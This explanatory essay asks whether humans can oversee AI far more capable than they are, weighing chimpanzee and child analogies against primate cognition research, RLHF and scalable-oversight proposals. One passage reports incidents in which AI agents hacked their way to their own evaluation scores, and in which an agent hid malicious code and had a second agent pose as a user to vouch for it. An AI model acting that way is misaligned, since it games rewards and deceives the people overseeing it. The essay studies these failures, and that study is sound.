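# Chimpanzees overseeing humans, children overseeing adults: what very large gaps in ability imply for supervising AI

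## What is claimed when people say a chimpanzee could not supervise a human?

Overseeing, or supervising, an artificial intelligence (AI) system means judging what it does well enough to reward, correct or stop it. Developers rely on oversight during training, when people's judgments shape what a system learns, and during use, when people watch for behaviour they want to prevent. People have long questioned whether oversight would still work once systems become far more capable than the people judging them. Those who expect it to fail often argue by comparison that a chimpanzee could not supervise a human and a small child could not supervise an adult.

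In each of these pairs, the overseer judges the overseen, and the capability gap is the difference in their ability. The gap can vary a good deal from task to task. For example, a pocket calculator is much better than its owner at long division but much worse at nearly everything else.

An overseer has to see the behaviour (or a fair sample of it), understand it, judge whether it is good, and be able to act on that judgment. A building inspector, for example, can see the wiring in a half-finished house only if the electrician has not yet plastered over it. She has to know how much current a wire of that thickness can carry and decide whether the work meets the code, and her opinion matters because she can refuse the certificate. If any one of these is missing, the inspection is useless, but the remedy depends on which one it is.

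### How training depends on human judgment

Chatbot developers lean heavily on a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards outputs that human raters prefer. Raters look at two answers to the same request and pick the better one. From a large number of such picks the developers fit a second model, the reward model, which gives every answer a score r. In the usual version, the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

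P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The developers then train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. This procedure doesn't directly check whether an answer is true or advice is sound, so anything the chatbot learns about quality at this stage comes from what raters liked.

The formula also shows what happens when raters can't reliably tell which answer is better. Suppose A is the better answer and raters pick it a share q of the time. The fitted scores then differ by ln(q / (1 − q)). With q at 0.9, A scores about 2.2 higher and training pushes the chatbot towards the better answer. If raters are guessing, q is 0.5, the difference is zero, and the chatbot learns nothing from the pair. But if B is wrong but so persuasive that raters pick A only 30% of the time, the difference is about −0.85 and training pushes the chatbot towards the wrong answer.

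Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let weaker overseers supervise stronger systems. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes the aim as supervision that remains reliable after models reach broadly human-level performance. Most proposals give the overseer help from AI. In debate, a model argues both sides of a question and a human judge picks the answer. In related methods, an assistant model critiques another model's work, and people train both models with the same kind of feedback.

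Bowman and colleagues tested a much plainer method, in which people questioned an unreliable chatbot. They chose tasks on which the chatbot did better than ordinary participants but worse than experts, a setup known as sandwiching. Some participants answered specialised exam questions, while others had five minutes to answer questions about a story of some 5,000 words. With the chatbot's help, they beat the chatbot alone by about 10 percentage points and their own unaided scores by up to 36. The sample was tiny, with five people per task, and the researchers excluded one person from each task who already outscored the model unaided. The gap in ability was also of a mild kind, since participants lacked facts or reading time but could follow the chatbot's explanations. It is not obvious that a chimpanzee's difficulty with human affairs is similar.

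### The argument, premise by premise

People who use the chimpanzee comparison rarely set it out in full. It seems to come to this:

1. A chimpanzee cannot supervise a human.
2. The reason is the size of the gap in ability between them.
3. AI will come to exceed humans by a gap as large.
4. So human oversight of AI will fail completely.

Premise 1 is vague until someone names the task, even though it looks too obvious to need defending. A chimpanzee presumably could not audit a human's accounts, but it might be able to tell whether a human has brought food. Assessing the premise therefore depends on how chimpanzees differ from humans and what a chimpanzee can judge.

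Premise 2 is a much stronger claim than it appears. The conclusion follows only if a gap this large would defeat any overseer, whatever that overseer lacks and whatever tools it has. A single case of working supervision across an equally large gap would refute that claim, which is why other comparisons matter. A small child lacks different things than a chimpanzee does, and will grow up speaking the adult's language. Some children in history have held formal authority over adults. Babies and some animals appear to get their way with far cleverer beings. Even a checking procedure with almost no ability can work, as when a till that has to balance at closing time exposes a cashier through simple arithmetic. If any of these overseers succeeds, the size of the gap cannot be the whole explanation for the chimpanzee's failure.

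Premise 3 is partly a forecast. Some of the most alarming recent versions come from Paul Christiano, a researcher who helped develop RLHF at OpenAI and now runs the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit. He told an audience in Toronto that, based on the trend since 2018, the world could within four years have billions of AI systems that outperform the best humans at everything, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). *Paul Christiano* (2026), by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, summarises his view that, if nobody slows development, there is a one-in-three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year.

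Even if both forecasts are right, premise 3 as stated does not follow. An AI could outperform the best human at everything without being as far above humans as humans are above chimpanzees, just as a chess champion can beat every rival without being that far above them. We would also need some reason to think that the two gaps are of the same kind, so that their sizes can be compared.

The premises do not show that oversight would fail completely. It might get worse in proportion to the gap, in which case some oversight would remain even across a very large one, or it might work up to a certain gap and then fail almost entirely. The premises also leave out stepwise oversight, in which humans supervise a system slightly more capable than themselves, that system supervises a slightly more capable one, and so on, so that nobody has to supervise across the whole gap at once. According to Antena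 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI*, Christiano included using weaker models to supervise stronger ones among the techniques not yet shown to work. It may still turn out to work, and the chimpanzee comparison gives no reason to think it will or won't, since no chain of intermediate overseers connects chimpanzees to humans.

### What "cannot supervise" might mean

People who accept premise 1 can mean three different things by it. The overseer may be unable to understand the behaviour. It may be unable to reward the right behaviour, and so encourage something other than what it wanted. Or it may be unable to enforce its decision, because the one being overseen can ignore, evade or overpower the overseer.

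Any of these can occur without the others. The trustee of a pension fund may understand none of her manager's trades and still pay him by results and dismiss him when the results are bad. A novice can train a chess program by rewarding wins, without following any of its moves. A head teacher may understand every lesson in the school and have full power over the staff, but if she pays bonuses for test scores, the staff will teach to the test. A prisoner may see what his guards are doing and judge it correctly, but be unable to do anything about it.

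The chimpanzee comparison is persuasive because humans do more or less as they like with chimpanzees. Humans clear their forests, keep them in zoos and largely decide whether the species survives. But this bears directly only on enforcement. No chimpanzee has ever had the job of inspecting a human's work, with some training in what to look for and a wage to withhold, so nobody has seen one fail at it. People have only seen chimpanzees lose out to a species over which they never had any power.

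Humans build AI systems, choose their training and own the machines they run on, so they start from a different position than chimpanzees did with humans. They may well lose that position, and a large gap in ability is one obvious way to lose it. But human dominance over chimpanzees suggests only that the weaker side should expect to lose an open contest across a gap of that size. It has no direct bearing on whether the weaker side could have avoided the contest by judging and rewarding the stronger side well enough beforehand.

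A defender of the comparison could reasonably reply that the three failures may lead into one another. Overseers who do not understand a system's behaviour might reward the wrong things, which might give the system aims nobody intended and start a contest the overseers cannot win. This worry is serious, but it depends on several causal steps, any of which could be false, and the evidence for the earlier steps cannot come from relations between humans and apes.

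### Where the comparison comes from

The older texts are nearly all about dominance. In June 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler, then a sheep farmer in New Zealand, published a letter titled "Darwin among the Machines" in the Christchurch newspaper *The Press*. He wrote that machines were evolving far faster than animals or plants, and that humans were creating their own successors. In time, man would become to the machine what the horse and the dog are to man. Butler supposed that life might be quite comfortable for humans then, since people generally treat their domestic animals kindly, but he ended by calling for war to the death against machines of every sort. He used horses and dogs as examples of creatures whose lives depend on the decisions of others, not as judges of anyone's work.

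The philosopher Nick Bostrom opened his book *Superintelligence* (2014) with a fable. A flock of sparrows, tired from building nests, decides to find an owl chick and raise it as a helper. One sparrow objects that they should first work out how to tame an owl. The others reply that finding an egg will be hard enough, and fly off to look for one. The few who stay behind discover how hard it is to plan the taming without an owl to practise on. Bostrom leaves the story unfinished. The sparrows' situation is closer to an AI developer's than that of Butler's horses, because the sparrows choose to bring in the stronger creature and will raise it themselves. But their problem too is mainly one of enforcement, since a sparrow can probably tell whether a nest is any good but cannot make an owl keep building them.

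The version with apes comes from *Human Compatible* (2019), by the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell. Russell notes that the gorilla's ancestors accidentally gave rise to the human lineage, and that gorillas now survive only as far as humans allow. His "gorilla problem" is whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world with much more intelligent machines. He is asking who ends up in charge, and does not claim that gorillas tried to supervise humans and failed.

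After RLHF made human judgment part of training, writers began to use comparisons in which the weaker party is actually in charge, such as Ajeya Cotra's eight-year-old who must hire adults and Leopold Aschenbrenner's first graders. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work on neural networks underlies much of modern AI, made a similar comparison in November 2026. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) quotes him asking how a relatively unintelligent human could supervise a much more intelligent system, and likening this to a five-year-old supervising "an extremely tough adult". His question is about intelligence, but "tough" suggests an adult who won't obey, and even a genius child would have trouble enforcing orders on such an adult. Hinton added that nature offers few examples of the less intelligent controlling the more intelligent, though elsewhere he has emphasized one, a baby controlling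 its mother.

Hinton was speaking at the Hinton Lectures, where Christiano was that year's lecturer. The AI Safety Foundation's *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026* (2026) lists three evenings in Toronto from 9 to 11 November, on alignment, oversight and coordination. Christiano told his audience that humanity had created a "second species", more numerous and more intelligent than itself, and that conflict between the two was likely to intensify. This is similar to Russell's picture, except that the conflict has already begun. El Diario de Sonora's *Miembro de la junta de OpenAI advierte que un accidente de IA* (2026) reports the remark in Spanish, so his English wording may have been somewhat different.

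Christiano's definition of an AI takeover, by contrast, does not rely on a comparison between species. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), the published version of his lecture, defines a takeover as a situation in which AI systems are in control and anyone who wanted to stop them would be as ineffective as a single person trying to stop the US military. That person could be just as intelligent as the soldiers and still lack the power to stop them, because a lack of power does not require a gap in ability.

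Christiano's doubts about understanding and reward are separate from this, and he argues for them on other grounds. A month before the lectures, he told reporters that large parts of AI development will soon be "extremely hard" for humans to follow, so people will have to rely on AI to review AI. He also said that RLHF "will probably break down at some point". Both remarks come from BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*. Rob Wiblin's introduction to the published lectures adds the more specific difficulty that models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly when developers penalise cheating.

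Christiano's main evidence comes from incidents earlier in 2026. In one, OpenAI was testing agents in a supposedly isolated environment, and they found that cheating was the quickest way to complete their tasks. They broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts code and models, to learn how OpenAI was evaluating them. In less than a week, according to El Diario de Sonora's report of Christiano's account, they controlled parts of OpenAI's internal systems and were giving themselves high scores. Field describes the other case, in which a Claude agent being evaluated by the UK's AI Security Institute posted malicious code, hid the evidence from the human maintainer, and set up a second agent to pose as a user and vouch for the request.

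Both are serious failures of oversight. OpenAI's agents in effect captured the reward, since they came to control the scoring. But investigators could reconstruct afterwards what the agents had done, and Christiano could explain it to a lay audience in an evening. The overseers understood the behaviour well enough once they saw it, but they saw it too late. An agent can cause failures like these if it can hide what it is doing for a few days, and people of ordinary ability often do that to one another.

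## What separates chimpanzees from humans, and what can a chimpanzee judge?

The second premise of the chimpanzee argument treats the difference between chimpanzees and humans as a single gap of some size. But small children, at least, do not outperform chimpanzees by a roughly similar margin on every mental task, even though human brains are about three times as large as those of the other great apes.

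### Children and apes on the same tests

For *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), Herrmann, Call and colleagues gave 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The children had been talking for about a year but could not yet read. The apes lived in sanctuaries and care centres in Africa and Indonesia and had grown up around human keepers. Ten tasks dealt with objects, such as keeping track of a treat under a cup while an experimenter moved the cups around. The other six dealt with people, such as working out from someone's failed attempts which cup they were trying to open.

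| Share of correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All object tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Tracking a treat as cups swap places | 57% | 70% | 47% |
| Pulling in a treat with a stick | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Choosing a cup by its rattle | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Copying a demonstrated solution | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Showing a person which cup holds the treat | 72% | 74% | 73% |
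| Working out what a person is trying to do | 85% | 59% | 56% |

The children's lead over the chimpanzees was larger with people than with objects, whereas greater general intelligence alone should have produced similar leads in both. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have evolved special skills for learning from and communicating with others. These skills appear early, and children use them to learn everything else their group knows. The researchers call this the cultural intelligence hypothesis.

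The children's 38-point lead on the social tasks is narrower than it looks, because about two-thirds of it comes from a single task. In that task, a person demonstrates how to solve a simple problem. Children nearly always copied the solution and chimpanzees hardly ever did. The task has only three trials, but it counts for a third of the overall score, which equals the average of three groups of tasks, because it makes up one of those groups by itself.

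Researchers have since given all or part of the battery to ten more primate species, according to the review *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals*. Bonobos performed much like chimpanzees. More surprisingly, when Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012) tested 13 macaques and five baboons in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, the monkeys performed largely as well as the apes. The macaques beat the chimpanzees at following a person's gaze and working out what the person wanted. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports that ravens also matched great apes on a similar battery.

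Monkeys and apes may really be this similar. But Schmitt and colleagues point out that many of the tasks come from child psychology, were designed to bring out human skills, and may be too hard for monkeys and apes to reveal differences between them. If so, the tasks also measure the gap between chimpanzees and humans poorly. The battery can show that children do better than chimpanzees at some skills and not at others, but we should not read 74 against 36 as the size of that gap.

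Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017), in *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, object to comparing these apes with these children. In the studies they reviewed, including this one, the apes were in cages, were mostly much older than the children, and had grown up in institutions. The children had spent their whole lives with people who point at things and hand them over. In an earlier study of pointing, the only two apes raised in a human cultural environment did about as well as the children. Herrmann and colleagues had already tried to address some of these objections. They reported that an animal's boldness with new people and objects did not predict its social scores, and that earlier studies using these tasks had found no significant difference between having a human partner and having an ape partner.

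They had no such answer about upbringing, but their hypothesis also predicts that a child raised outside any human culture would develop few distinctively human skills, so they too think upbringing matters enormously. The disagreement is over how many of those skills an ape raised like a human child would develop. Some such apes have done as well as toddlers on particular tasks, but none has mastered a language as children do.

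### A difference of degree or of kind

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich takes the cultural explanation furthest. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), he argues that humans owe their success less to individual cleverness than to accumulated tools and know-how that no one person could have invented. European explorers starved in places where local people lived well, because the explorers did not know how to find the food or make it safe to eat. Some groups that became small and isolated lost complex skills such as boat-building.

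A toy calculation shows why copying matters. Suppose each generation keeps a fraction f of what its parents knew and adds a fixed amount a of its own. Knowledge then levels off at a / (1 − f). With f at 0.5, that is twice what one generation can discover, and with f at 0.99, it is a hundred times as much. If people also build new discoveries out of old ones, adding a further fraction g of the existing stock, knowledge levels off only if f + g is below 1. Otherwise it keeps growing. So a difference of degree in how well two species copy could eventually lead their descendants to live in entirely different ways. Language and deliberate teaching raise f, since a teacher can explain why a step matters or warn of a danger the pupil has never met.

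Chimpanzees may be nearer that threshold than their 10% for copying suggests. Yamamoto (2021), in *“Unwilling” versus “Unable”*, describes five chimpanzees that had been dipping a straw into juice and licking it. After watching another chimpanzee or a human suck through the straw, all five switched to the better method. In other experiments, chimpanzees stuck with what they knew even when shown a better technique. Yamamoto suspects that chimpanzees can often do things they aren't inclined to do. According to *Brokering peace in the ape (culture) wars*, the primatologist Christophe Boesch objected for years that researchers unfairly want proof of imitation or teaching before they credit apes with culture, when they ask for no such proof with humans.

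Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli think the difference lies in how individual minds reason. In "Darwin's mistake" (2008), they argued that other animals can respond to relations they perceive, such as one stick being longer than another, but that only humans reason about relations between relations. Analogy is the standard example. To see that a key is to a lock as a password is to an account, one has to ignore what the four things look like and compare the roles they play. The three researchers think the same ability lies behind human ideas of things nobody can see, such as gravity or another person's beliefs. If so, the difference is one of kind, and animals could not overcome it by getting better at copying.

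Some of the evidence fits. In the trap-tube test, an animal has to push food out of a clear tube without letting it drop into a hole, and Volter and Call (2014) report that only two of five chimpanzees managed it. In the 2007 battery, children beat chimpanzees at all three causal tasks in which they had to judge before acting. Herrmann and colleagues admit that a general grasp of unobserved causes, including other people's thoughts, could also explain their results. But the success of the two chimpanzees that solved the trap tube is hard to reconcile with a clean break between the species.

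Which account is right matters in practice. On the cultural account, a chimpanzee overseer mainly lacks knowledge that humans get from one another, and people have hardly any way to pass it on to a chimpanzee. If Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli are right, the chimpanzee could not use much of that knowledge even if it received it.

### What a chimpanzee can tell about a person

An overseer often needs to know whether someone who failed to do a job was trying to do it. Call, Hare and colleagues (2004), in *'Unwilling' versus 'unable'*, tested whether chimpanzees can tell. An experimenter repeatedly passed food to a chimpanzee through a glass panel, but on some trials he did not. Sometimes he was unwilling, and stared at the food, ate it himself or teased the chimpanzee with it. At other times he was unable, because he dropped the food on the way or could not force it through a small hole. According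 to Tomasello (2022), in *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes*, each unwilling act had unable counterparts in which the food's movement and the direction of the experimenter's gaze were much the same. Without any training, the chimpanzees left sooner and produced more behaviours when he was unwilling. Tomasello interprets this as impatience with someone who is unwilling and patience with someone who is unable.

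This is a real judgment about a human's motives, but it doesn't take an especially powerful mind. Behne, Carpenter and colleagues, in *Unwilling versus unable*, found the same ability in nine-month-old babies but not in six-month-olds. Schünemann, Keller and colleagues (2021), in *Dogs distinguish human intentional and unintentional action*, found it in dogs. Chimpanzees don't always make this judgment, either. In an older experiment that Tomasello describes, they did not prefer a person who had spilled their juice by accident to one who had poured it onto the floor on purpose.

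Chimpanzees are sharper when they compete for food. A low-ranking chimpanzee will go for food that a dominant one cannot see, or did not see being hidden, and leave the rest alone. Chimpanzees can also recognise what a stranger is after. *Spontaneous Altruism by Chimpanzees and Young Children* (Warneken, Hare and colleagues, 2007) found that they helped an unfamiliar human as readily as human infants did, with or without a reward. Apes also seem to notice when they do not know something. If they have not seen which of two tubes contains food, they bend down and look before choosing, but they usually skip this step if they have. Checking when they don't know is a useful habit in an overseer.

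Experiments on generous and selfish people come closer to supervision, since the chimpanzee has to form an opinion of someone and act on it. In *Do Chimpanzees Learn Reputation by Observation?* (Subiaul, Vonk and colleagues, 2008), seven chimpanzees watched two strangers, one who always gave food to a person the chimpanzees knew and one who always refused. At first the chimpanzees begged from either stranger, but after more demonstrations they favoured the generous one. They then preferred generous people among new pairs of strangers at the first opportunity. In a third experiment, four chimpanzees watched humans being generous or selfish to other chimpanzees, and Subiaul and colleagues report that three of them chose the new generous person on the first trial.

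These findings come from tiny samples, and other results conflict with them. The review *The Origin of Social Evaluation, Social Eavesdropping, Reputation Formation, Image Scoring* describes one study in which chimpanzees could tell nice people from nasty ones after watching them interact with someone else, but not after interacting with them directly. That pattern is hard to explain except by chance or a quirk of the procedure.

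In *Effects of indirect reputation and type of rearing on food choices*, Bueno-Guerra, Colell and Call used a demonstration that involved no food. Eighteen chimpanzees watched one experimenter hit a human victim. When the aggressor and a kinder experimenter later offered them equal amounts of food, most chose at random, and three adolescent males consistently chose the aggressor. So chimpanzees may keep track of who hands out food without caring, as people would, about who behaves well. They do sometimes return favours, at least to one another. In an experiment described in *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature*, chimpanzees made more generous choices after others had been generous to them, as did seven-year-old children but not five-year-olds.

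### What is out of reach

In nearly all these experiments, the chimpanzee sees all of the behaviour, and what matters about it happens within a minute or so. In most of the work that people are paid to supervise, the supervisor sees only part of the behaviour, or what matters about it takes longer to happen.

To judge a plan, an overseer has to ask whether its steps would lead to the intended result. The closest experiments with apes involve only a single step. Human-raised chimpanzees watched a person do something odd, such as turning on a light with a foot. They tended to copy the odd method unless the person's hands had been full, as if they understood that the person had no choice. A follow-up tested whether mother-raised apes understood why a person had picked a particular tool, and only the orangutans did. Tomasello therefore makes much weaker claims about apes' understanding of other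 people's plans than about their understanding of goals.

An overseer also has to allow for people who are sincerely mistaken. Krachun, Carpenter and colleagues note in *A New Change-of-Contents False Belief Test* that chimpanzees had consistently failed the few false-belief tests that compared them with children. In some later experiments, apes looked towards the place where a mistaken person was about to search, which may mean they understood the mistake. Tomasello is unconvinced, because the apes did not have to act on that understanding.

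A chimpanzee cannot check a written record because it cannot read. Some chimpanzees have learned to communicate with symbols, but using a symbol to ask for a banana takes much less ability than noticing that last month's food bill is too high.

Delayed effects are probably worse, because a chimpanzee would judge them confidently and wrongly. Suppose a vet gives a chimpanzee a painful injection that saves its life, and a visitor feeds it sweets that rot its teeth. The chimpanzee cannot connect the injection with its recovery weeks later, so it would surely choose the visitor. A human trained by RLHF on the chimpanzee's choices would learn to bring sweets.

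An unreliable rater does less harm than one who is consistently wrong. Chimpanzees worked out what a person was trying to do 59% of the time, when guessing would have scored about 50%. At that accuracy, the reward-model formula would still score the better answer about 0.36 higher than the worse one, compared with about 1.7 higher at the children's 85%. But the vet would score below the visitor, and collecting more of the chimpanzee's opinions would only make that mistake more certain.

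### Chimpanzees and leopards

None of this explains why humans control chimpanzees' lives, which is most of what makes the comparison persuasive. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that this is a single case and looks for others. Chimpanzees are presumably cleverer than the lions and leopards they live alongside, yet they do not dominate the forest, and leopards quite often kill them. The author, who calls the post "underinformed musings", knows of no general pattern in which the smarter animal controls the less smart one or is safe from it. Humans might therefore be dominant because they have crossed some threshold that other animals have not. There could be another threshold between humans and AI, but the author sees no good reason to be, say, 90% confident of it.

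One reply is that leopards and chimpanzees are both below the threshold, so the relations between them may tell us nothing about what intelligence does for a species above it. This seems right, so the leopard example cannot show that humans would be safe from something more intelligent. It is still evidence against a simple rule that the species with the bigger brain wins. A chimpanzee's brain is several times the size of a dog's, but chimpanzees have gained nothing like the power over dogs that humans have over chimpanzees.

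Another commenter argued that a conflict need not be like chess, where the cleverer side wins. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who shows the other that he can no longer steer will beat any rational opponent who wants to live. Less intelligence can even be an advantage, because it is easier to believe that a stupid driver won't swerve. But this strategy requires a threat that the other side fears, and chimpanzees have no such threat to make against humanity.

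Most of the replies tried to identify the threshold. Some proposed weapons, and one person put shelter and food storage first. The most popular answer was accumulated knowledge, and one commenter, summarising Henrich, added that chimpanzees do better than people on some tests of working memory and reaction speed. Another claimed that individual humans and chimpanzees are equally intelligent and that only imitation separates them. The children's scores on the rattle task make that claim hard to accept.

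The better argument for knowledge comes from history. One of the commenters quotes the writer David Chapman, who says that for hundreds of thousands of years humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees. That may be too strong, because early humans already depended on cooking and grinding methods that they had to learn from one another, as another participant objected. But people with brains much like ours lived for most of their history without farms, cities or guns, and they had no power over whether chimpanzees survived as a species. A wider gap between individual human and chimpanzee brains therefore doesn't explain how their descendants gained that power.

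## Could AI stand to humans as humans stand to chimpanzees?

The third premise of the chimpanzee argument is that AI will exceed humans by as much as humans exceed chimpanzees. But two gaps of the same size can differ in whether time and training would close them. A new clerk may be as unable to check a tax return on her first morning as a chimpanzee is, yet do it well a year later, while the chimpanzee will never learn. Time and training would therefore help people supervise advanced AI only if their position is like the clerk's.

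### Reasons to think the gaps are alike

In 2017 François Chollet, who created the machine-learning library Keras, published an essay arguing that AI could not rapidly improve itself far beyond human level. He complained that people who expect this treat intelligence as a superpower. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) that he thought "superpower" a good description of human intelligence from a chimpanzee's point of view.

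Yudkowsky asks of every argument against superhuman intelligence why it doesn't also prove that humans can't be much more capable than chimpanzees. Chollet had pointed out that people with exceptional IQs don't take over the world. Yudkowsky replies that all human brains have nearly the same design, so we can learn little from the differences between them about what another design could do. Humans reached the Moon even though the cleverest chimpanzees don't build rockets. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks human ability is the upper limit, but a mind could far exceed human ability and still be able to explain itself to us.

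Yudkowsky argues that AI might not be able to stand to humans as humans stand to chimpanzees. Suppose someone in 1517 had seen the design of a modern air conditioner, which cools a house by compressing a gas, releasing the heat outdoors and letting the gas expand again. Nobody then knew how a gas's pressure relates to its temperature, so nobody could have recognised that the design would cool a house before feeling the result. Yudkowsky thinks the gap between humans and chimpanzees is similar but much larger.

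The two cases seem less alike than that. People in 1517 had brains like ours, and a patient teacher could probably have explained the principle in an afternoon using a bicycle pump, which heats up as it compresses air. They could also have judged the machine by whether the room got cooler. They would have missed only the slower harms, which anyone might miss. Manufacturers filled refrigerators and air conditioners with chlorofluorocarbons from about 1930, and chemists took more than forty years to realise that these gases could destroy the ozone layer.

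In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) used "weak superhumanity" for a mind like ours that runs much faster, and "strong superhumanity" for one that differs in kind. He imagined running a dog's mind at very high speed, and doubted that even a thousand years of a dog's life would produce a human insight, though he allowed that cleverly rewiring the dog's mind first might change the result. If AI becomes strongly superhuman, giving people more time to think may help them no more than it would help the dog.

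Even weak superhumanity, which means thinking faster than humans but not otherwise better, could defeat an overseer without using any idea the overseer couldn't understand. Vinge imagines us locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than we do. While a master spent one minute on a decision, we would have nearly two years to prepare for the next one. Over the years, we would surely come up with some "helpful advice" that happened to set us free.

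The linguist Noam Chomsky gives a biological reason to expect differences of kind. Rats can learn complicated mazes, but according to Chomsky (2014), in *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding*, no amount of training will get a rat through a maze that depends on prime numbers, because it has no concept of a prime. He returns to this example in *Noam Chomsky and Andrea Moro on the Limits of Our Comprehension*, where he asks whether people who deny that humans have such limits think we are some kind of angels. An organism's genes rule out some abilities in the course of providing others, so the genes that give us arms and legs also prevent us from growing wings. Chomsky expects the same of minds. There may be problems that humans cannot solve but that a differently built mind would find easy.

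It would be surprising if humans had no such limits. But an overseer can sometimes check work without having the concept behind it. A rat that can't run the prime-number maze can still tell whether another animal has come back with the cheese. Chomsky's own account of the history of physics contains a better example. Newton thought it absurd that one body could act on another across empty space, and Chomsky believes that scientists never made sense of it and settled for understanding their theories instead of the world. Yet anyone who can do the calculations can use Newton's theory to predict an eclipse and then check whether it happens.

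### Can humans understand any explanation?

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, thinks that humans can understand anything that can be explained. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, a forum post, quotes his reply to the astrophysicist Martin Rees from his book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). Rees had suggested that parts of reality may be beyond our brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch replies that if our brains lack only speed or memory, computers can supply it, as pencil and paper have done for centuries. If they lack something that no amount of computing could supply, he thinks Rees is claiming that the world can't be explained, which is no better than appealing to the supernatural.

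The part about speed and memory relies on a well-established idea in computer science. Above a fairly low threshold of complexity, any computer can run any program that another computer can, given enough time and memory. A simple pocket calculator is below the threshold, so there are programs it can't run however long it has. Deutsch argues that human brains are above the threshold, and that human minds are also universal in the further sense that they can create any explanation.

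Deutsch therefore accepts that apes and humans differ in kind but denies that there is another such gap above us. In Patel's interview with him, *David Deutsch*, he even guessed that an ape's brain could run a human mind if someone could make the necessary changes neuron by neuron. This is much like Vinge's rewired dog, except that Deutsch thinks humans have already had the rewiring.

Deutsch's charge of supernaturalism is less convincing. An explanation could be beyond humans but within reach of some other mind, just as the prime-number maze baffles the rat but not the person who built it. Chomsky replies that something can be infinite and still have limits. English, for example, has infinitely many sentences but doesn't include any Greek ones. Human knowledge might likewise grow forever and still leave some things out.

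People who replied to *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* added that carrying out a calculation is different from understanding it. One thought that a kindergarten child could learn every operation of Boolean logic, the algebra of true and false that computer chips use, but would have no idea what the operations were for and might not notice after forgetting one. An overseer who checks a long AI-written proof this way can confirm that each line follows from the last but miss that the theorem is irrelevant to the problem she wanted solved.

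### How far time and help can take an overseer

In a series of posts in 2018 and 2019, Christiano developed a related idea, also called universality, that is more directly about oversight. Suppose an overseer can take as long as she likes over a question, break it into easier ones and pass those to helpers, who can do the same. If she and her helpers are below a certain level of ability, extra time and people soon stop helping. A thousand chimpanzees could not audit a company's accounts even if they had a thousand years. Above that level, more time and more helpers might extend the group's judgment without limit, so that it could eventually evaluate anything the AI had worked out. Christiano tried to define this property precisely, but he did not prove that any group of humans has it.

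Even a group above the threshold might be hopelessly slow. Suppose a question is 1,000 times too hard to answer directly, and splitting a question always produces three new ones, each half as hard. After ten rounds there are 59,049 questions, all easy enough to answer, which a large firm could manage. But if each new question is 90% as hard as the one it came from, the group needs 66 rounds and ends up with about 3 × 10³¹ questions. If everyone on Earth answered one question a second, finishing would take thousands of times the age of the universe. This group could answer the original question in theory, but in practice it would be no more able to do so than the chimpanzees.

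Deutsch accepts limits of this sort. He told Patel that some versions of the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, would take longer than the age of the universe to solve. He also thinks that people could use whatever technology makes an AI fast to speed up their own thinking. That may eventually be true, but an overseer who has to make a decision today can think only as fast as people do now. If another AI helps her, she needs some reason to trust that AI too.

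Patel pressed Deutsch on the people at the lowest level of an American literacy survey, more than a fifth of those surveyed, who could not do tasks such as adding up a bank deposit slip. Deutsch said that unless they have brain damage, nothing about their brains stops them from learning about quantum computing, though they might first have to absorb much of an unfamiliar intellectual culture. He may be right, but a bank that needs its deposits checked today can't rely on people who have yet to learn how.

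To show that we will be in the chimpanzee's position, someone would have to identify a concept that people need in order to tell good AI work from bad, but couldn't learn even with excellent teachers and tools. In the essay *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, the philanthropist Holden Karnofsky imagines one called "glooble", which would be extremely useful to an AI but which humans couldn't understand even after centuries of effort. Karnofsky is not confident that AI will go so far beyond us, and it is hard to see how anyone could produce a real example, since we couldn't understand it. Those who side with Deutsch have the more practical task of showing that overseers could get the explanation they need before the decision is due, from a source they have good reason to believe.

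### A million lines of code and a new physics

In the *Superalignment* chapter of Situational Awareness (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on OpenAI's team for controlling superhuman AI, distinguishes two ways an AI's work could become too hard for humans to oversee. He calls an AI "quantitatively" superhuman if it produces, for example, about a million lines of complex code. A reviewer could understand a few lines at a time but would struggle to check them all. An AI assistant could help a great deal by pointing out that line 394,894 looks suspicious. He calls an AI "qualitatively" superhuman if its work is hard for the reviewer to understand at all, as quantum physics would be for someone who knows only Newtonian physics. He is much less hopeful that AI assistants would help in this second case.

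If a programmer can review 200 lines an hour, a hundred programmers could read all million lines in 50 hours each. But a security hole may depend on two lines in distant parts of the program, each harmless by itself, and a million lines contain about 500 billion pairs, too many for anyone to check. Reviewers have to rely on the program's organisation, or on an assistant, to work out which pairs matter. Aschenbrenner also imagines that the AI has written the code in a new language of its own, which reviewers would have to learn first.

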